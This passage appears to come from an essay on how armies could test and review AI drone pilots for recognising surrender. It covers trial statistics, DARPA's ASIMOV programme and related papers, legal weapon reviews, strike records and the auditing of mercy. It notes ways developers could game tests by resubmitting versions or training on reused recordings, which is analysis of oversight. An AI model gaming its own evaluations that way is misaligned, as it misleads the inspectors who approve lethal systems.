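Sparrow links the choice of standard to moral theory. Consequentialists, who judge the laws of war by their results, should accept the lowest standard, because a drone that meets it is no more likely than a soldier to kill a surrendering man. Kantians and others who base the laws of war on people's rights should demand at least reasonable effort, since an army owes a surrendering man no less when it sends a robot. Sparrow thinks they could arguably demand near perfection. He does not choose among the three standards.

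Under the lowest standard, an army whose pilots often ignored surrenders could approve a worse drone than an army whose pilots were careful. A consequentialist would also have to count how many people the drones attacked, because a machine that errs half as often but meets three times as many surrendering men will kill more of them. Requiring near perfection could instead ground a drone that missed one surrender in 1,000 and leave the work to pilots who missed one in 50, which would be hard to justify to the men who died as a result. Reasonable effort avoids both problems, and it requires more of a drone that can safely wait than of a frightened infantryman.

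To apply the lowest standard, an army would need to know how often its own pilots kill people who are surrendering. Sparrow writes that people often fail to recognise surrender, but he gives no figure, and the surveys of American soldiers in Iraq did not cover it. An army could review its own strike footage, or put pilots through the same test as the drone. But pilots in a test know they are being watched, so their results would be closer to the standard of reasonable effort than to their usual conduct. The test would also give only a rough figure. If pilots missed six of 300 staged surrenders, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent.

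### How many surrenders would a test need?

Suppose a drone's software recognises every surrender in a test. If its true rate of missed surrenders is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for *p* at the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large *n* that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 100 trials without a miss, an inspector can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the software misses fewer than about three surrenders in 100.

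Each miss increases the number of trials needed to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below a given level. The table gives the approximate numbers.

| To show that the drone misses fewer than | With no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 surrender in 50** | 150 | 240 | 310 |
| **1 in 100** | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| **1 in 1,000** | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| **1 in 10,000** | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

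An army could stage 300 surrenders in a few weeks, but it might need tens of thousands to show that a drone is nearly perfect. Even if a drone met Sparrow's highest standard, the army would struggle to prove it.

Passing also depends partly on luck. In a test of 300 trials that allows no misses, a drone that misses one surrender in 1,000 has about a one-in-four chance of failing, while a drone that misses one in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. A developer who fails may adjust the software and try again. If he submits 14 versions that each miss one surrender in 100, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one will pass. The inspector therefore has to know about the failed attempts too.

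The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 volunteers each surrender ten times in the same field, and the software either recognises a given volunteer every time or never does, the army has effectively run 30 trials, not 300. Thirty successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. Software that does well overall may also do badly in particular cases. If ten of the 300 trials involved a man who could raise just one arm, and the software recognised all ten, it might still miss a quarter of such men.

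### Staged surrenders and new software

Volunteers who act out surrender in a test know that nobody will shoot them. They are healthy and reasonably clean, and they make the gestures in the script. A man surrendering to a drone in combat may be shaking, deaf from an explosion or using one hand to hold a wound closed. He may crawl, or freeze with his rifle still slung across his back. Organisers can put mud on the volunteers and tell them to improvise, but can't wound them or make them believe they are about to die.

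Real combat footage would be better, but somebody has to decide which of the men in it were surrendering. In the cases that matter most, the pilot did not recognise the surrender and killed the man, so nobody can ask the victim what he meant. Soldiers would also change their behaviour once they learned how the drones reacted, so a result from the first month of a war might not hold in the sixth.

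The result also applies only to the software the inspector tested. An update for recognising a new enemy camouflage pattern may also change how the program interprets a man taking off his vest. Even without an update, the commander can invalidate the result by making the surrender warning less sensitive.

If each update required 3,000 staged surrenders and the army could stage 50 a day, testing would take 60 days. A drone maker at war may well want to update its software more often than that. Replaying recorded surrenders to the new version is much faster, but if the developer uses the same recordings every time, the software may improve on those recordings and nothing else, so the inspector should keep some secret. A recording also cannot show what a drone would have seen if it had flown lower or circled round for a second look.

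### The ASIMOV programme

Simulation is another way to run thousands of trials. DARPA has funded research into it since 2024 under a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). The programme, which does not build weapons, aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The result would be a set of "autonomy readiness levels", similar to the scales engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

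DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), planned two 12-month phases and set targets for the measuring method. In the first phase, the method had to be able to assess 80 per cent of the situations put to it and give the correct level in 68 per cent of trials that varied slightly. Both targets rose to 95 per cent in the second phase. The call mentions perfidy, which could include false surrenders, as a possible case for that phase.

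Kitware, an American software company, says it received $3.9 million (Kitware, 2024). A team from Kitware, the University of Pennsylvania and other organisations has since published a method and some results in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The method starts from the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which say that a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these down into 135 things that a simulator can measure, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. A language model turns written descriptions of a mission into simulated scenes, and the program then varies the weather, the position of bystanders and other conditions.

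Each measurement gets a difficulty rating, which runs from 10 to 100 in the paper's example. A trial is rated only as hard as its easiest condition, so finding a vehicle in thick fog at noon gets a low rating because the light is good. This stops a developer from claiming too much for one success. But the way the method combines results can give a drone a higher score when it does worse, which would mislead a commander who looked only at the scores. In a worked example, a drone passes three measurements rated 30, 50 and 80, and scores 30, the lowest of them, with 100 per cent confidence. On a second run it fails the easiest one. The method leaves the failure out of the score, which rises to 50, while the confidence figure falls to two-thirds.

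Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter that searched for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 versions of the mission. It classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy conditions. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders were likely. An inspector needs findings like this, because the drone would have passed a test of mission success alone. But none of the five results they report concerns surrender. If surrender were one of 135 measurements, a drone could fail it completely with little effect on its overall score, so surrender would need its own pass mark.

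The Australian team, at the University of New South Wales, shares its contract with Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). It has worked on how to combine different ethical measures. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), Akay, Tolley and Abbass assume that good measures of things like proportionality already exist, and ask how much weight each should have. They propose calculating the weights from how much each measure varies, because people cannot set them during thousands of simulations.

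In one invented example, a group of situations scores 15 for protecting friendly troops and 4 for proportionality, and another group scores 8 and 10. Weights calculated from the data alone rank the first group as the better place to use the weapon, by 9.94 to 8.92. Adding an expert's prior judgement moves nearly all the weight to proportionality, and the second group then ranks higher, by 9.86 to 4.77. The weapon's scores are the same in both calculations, so the ranking depends on how someone chose the weights.

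Akay and colleagues also write that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario, because they do not help to distinguish one option from another. This makes sense for a commander choosing between plans with equally high casualties, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to approve a weapon. If a drone killed every surrendering man in every simulation, the results would not vary, so the same reasoning would give those killings little weight.

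Both papers acknowledge American defence funding but do not name ASIMOV, so their connection to the programme is inferred from who holds the contracts. Arkin and colleagues, two of whom work at Lockheed Martin, present a third method. They start with the claim that the weapon acts ethically, which nobody can test directly, and divide it into smaller claims until each rests on something observable. They report no test results, and none of the three papers reports a test of whether a machine recognises surrender.

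The programme's design may explain part of this gap. DARPA acknowledges in its call that simulated data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors detect, and says it aims to measure how weapons reason about ethically complex situations, not how well they detect and classify objects. As with Arkin's ethical governor, good reasoning would not save a man whose surrender the camera software had missed. Diller and colleagues can at least separate errors in reasoning from errors in perception, because their simulator can give the drone either a camera image or a perfect description of the scene. If the drone spares a surrendering man only when it has the description, the fault is in its vision.

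### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine, before using it, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no method or tests for this review, and it does not require states to use an outside reviewer or publish the result. The same government therefore usually buys the weapon, judges whether it is lawful and decides who may read the judgement. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

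These reviews suit a rifle better than an AI drone pilot. Lawyers can check whether a rifle's ammunition causes unnecessary suffering and leave the question of whom to shoot to the soldier. An AI drone pilot does part of the soldier's job, so the lawyers also need to know how often it fails to recognise a surrender, which only engineers can tell them. They also review the weapon only for its expected use. A drone approved for hunting armoured vehicles in open country might later fly over a trench where soldiers are surrendering.

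The Pentagon has an additional procedure, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, repeated after changes to the system. According to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, but an AI drone pilot that hunted soldiers would need the review.

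The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense, a military news site. That is a large loophole, because armies at war usually have urgent needs. Congress has since narrowed it slightly. According to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the secretary of defence must tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last.

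The public learns much less. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. After the 2023 revision, officials became vaguer. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes one official who would not comment on any particular weapon and another who said the process had started but was classified. So an outsider cannot tell which weapons have passed or what the review required of them.

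The rules may also have changed again, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defence 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the chain of steps that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. This could help with the problem of updates, because new targeting software might then need a review even if the drone carrying it had not changed.

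Neither Article 36 nor the 2023 directive sets a maximum rate of missed surrenders or requires reviewers to test the drone with a staged surrender. Conscientious reviewers could still demand such a test, since without one they can hardly decide whether an AI drone pilot would obey Article 41, but hurried reviewers could accept a general assurance that the commander would use the drone lawfully.

### After the strike

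Some faults will appear only in use, so an army also needs records. Diller and colleagues log the simulated drone's position, what its software detected and what it decided, so that investigators can tell a failure of vision from a failure of reasoning. For a real strike, the record should also include the camera image, the software version, its sensitivity setting and the commander's instructions. If a drone killed a surrendering man because its software missed his raised hands, investigators would turn to the developer and whoever approved the tests. If the software would have given a surrender warning at the setting used when it passed those tests, but someone had since turned the sensitivity down, investigators would look for the person who changed it.

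A small attack drone usually destroys its camera and computer along with its target. It could transmit its pictures before impact, unless the enemy was jamming the radio. Sparrow pointed out that faked surrenders could go unpunished for similar reasons. Evidence of the drone's own mistakes can be lost in the same way.

Parts of the computer may survive, as they reportedly did in Zaporizhzhia, but the wreckage normally lands on the enemy's side. The army that launched the drone cannot examine it, and may dismiss whatever the enemy claims to have found. A second drone could film the attack from a distance and bring back the recording. This would be expensive to do every time, but an army could do it for one mission in ten, chosen at random so that nobody on the launching team knew which attacks would be filmed.

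Someone then has to watch the recordings. The software logs a missed surrender as a successful attack, so reviewers cannot find it by searching for errors. In the earlier example, drones on the sensitive setting attacked 932 people, one of whom was surrendering. If reviewers watched 100 of those recordings at random, they would have about an 11 per cent chance of finding him. On the less sensitive setting, where the drones killed six surrendering men, they would have slightly less than an even chance of finding any. They could improve their odds by starting with the attacks in which the software came close to giving a surrender warning, but that would not help with a man whose gesture it had missed completely. Reviewers could also ask prisoners, who may have seen what happened to others who raised their hands.

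Even a clear recording does not guarantee a proper investigation. An American aircraft filmed the two survivors of the September 2025 boat strike, and officials still disputed what the law required. States have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, but they control most of the evidence and have reasons not to investigate thoroughly. Additional Protocol I provides for an international fact-finding commission, which can open an inquiry only if the states concerned accept its authority. Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. An army that wanted others to trust its drones could let outsiders choose which recordings to review, but it would probably object that the footage revealed its positions and tactics.

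### Can anyone audit mercy?

An inspector can test whether a drone recognises surrender, because a drone that fires on a surrendering man has made a mistake. Mercy is harder to test. The law lets a drone either kill a bathing soldier or spare him, so the inspector has no correct answer to check against. An army could show film of the bather to a hundred of its own pilots and ask what they would do. But if half of them would fire, the inspector still would not know which half the drone should copy.

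An army that adopted a definite rule, such as sparing anyone who is undressed and unarmed, could test in the same way as for surrender whether a drone followed it. The test would not show whether sparing someone was wise or kind. The inspector also could not count acts of mercy from the strike records, because a drone that let a bathing soldier live might have failed to detect him or been short of battery.

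Some parts of honour are easier to check. Inspectors can look for a false red cross on the aircraft and search its instructions for any tactic that involves pretending to surrender. Arkin and colleagues propose a scale that includes a letter for honour, which would be much harder to award. Two assessors could watch the same attack, understand the facts correctly, and still disagree about whether it deserved the letter.

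Existing measures could even penalise mercy. DARPA describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of ASIMOV, and Diller and colleagues report mission accomplishment as one of their five results. If a drone's mission is to attack the enemy soldiers along a river and it leaves the bather alone, its mission score goes down, as Lussu's would have when he lowered his rifle.
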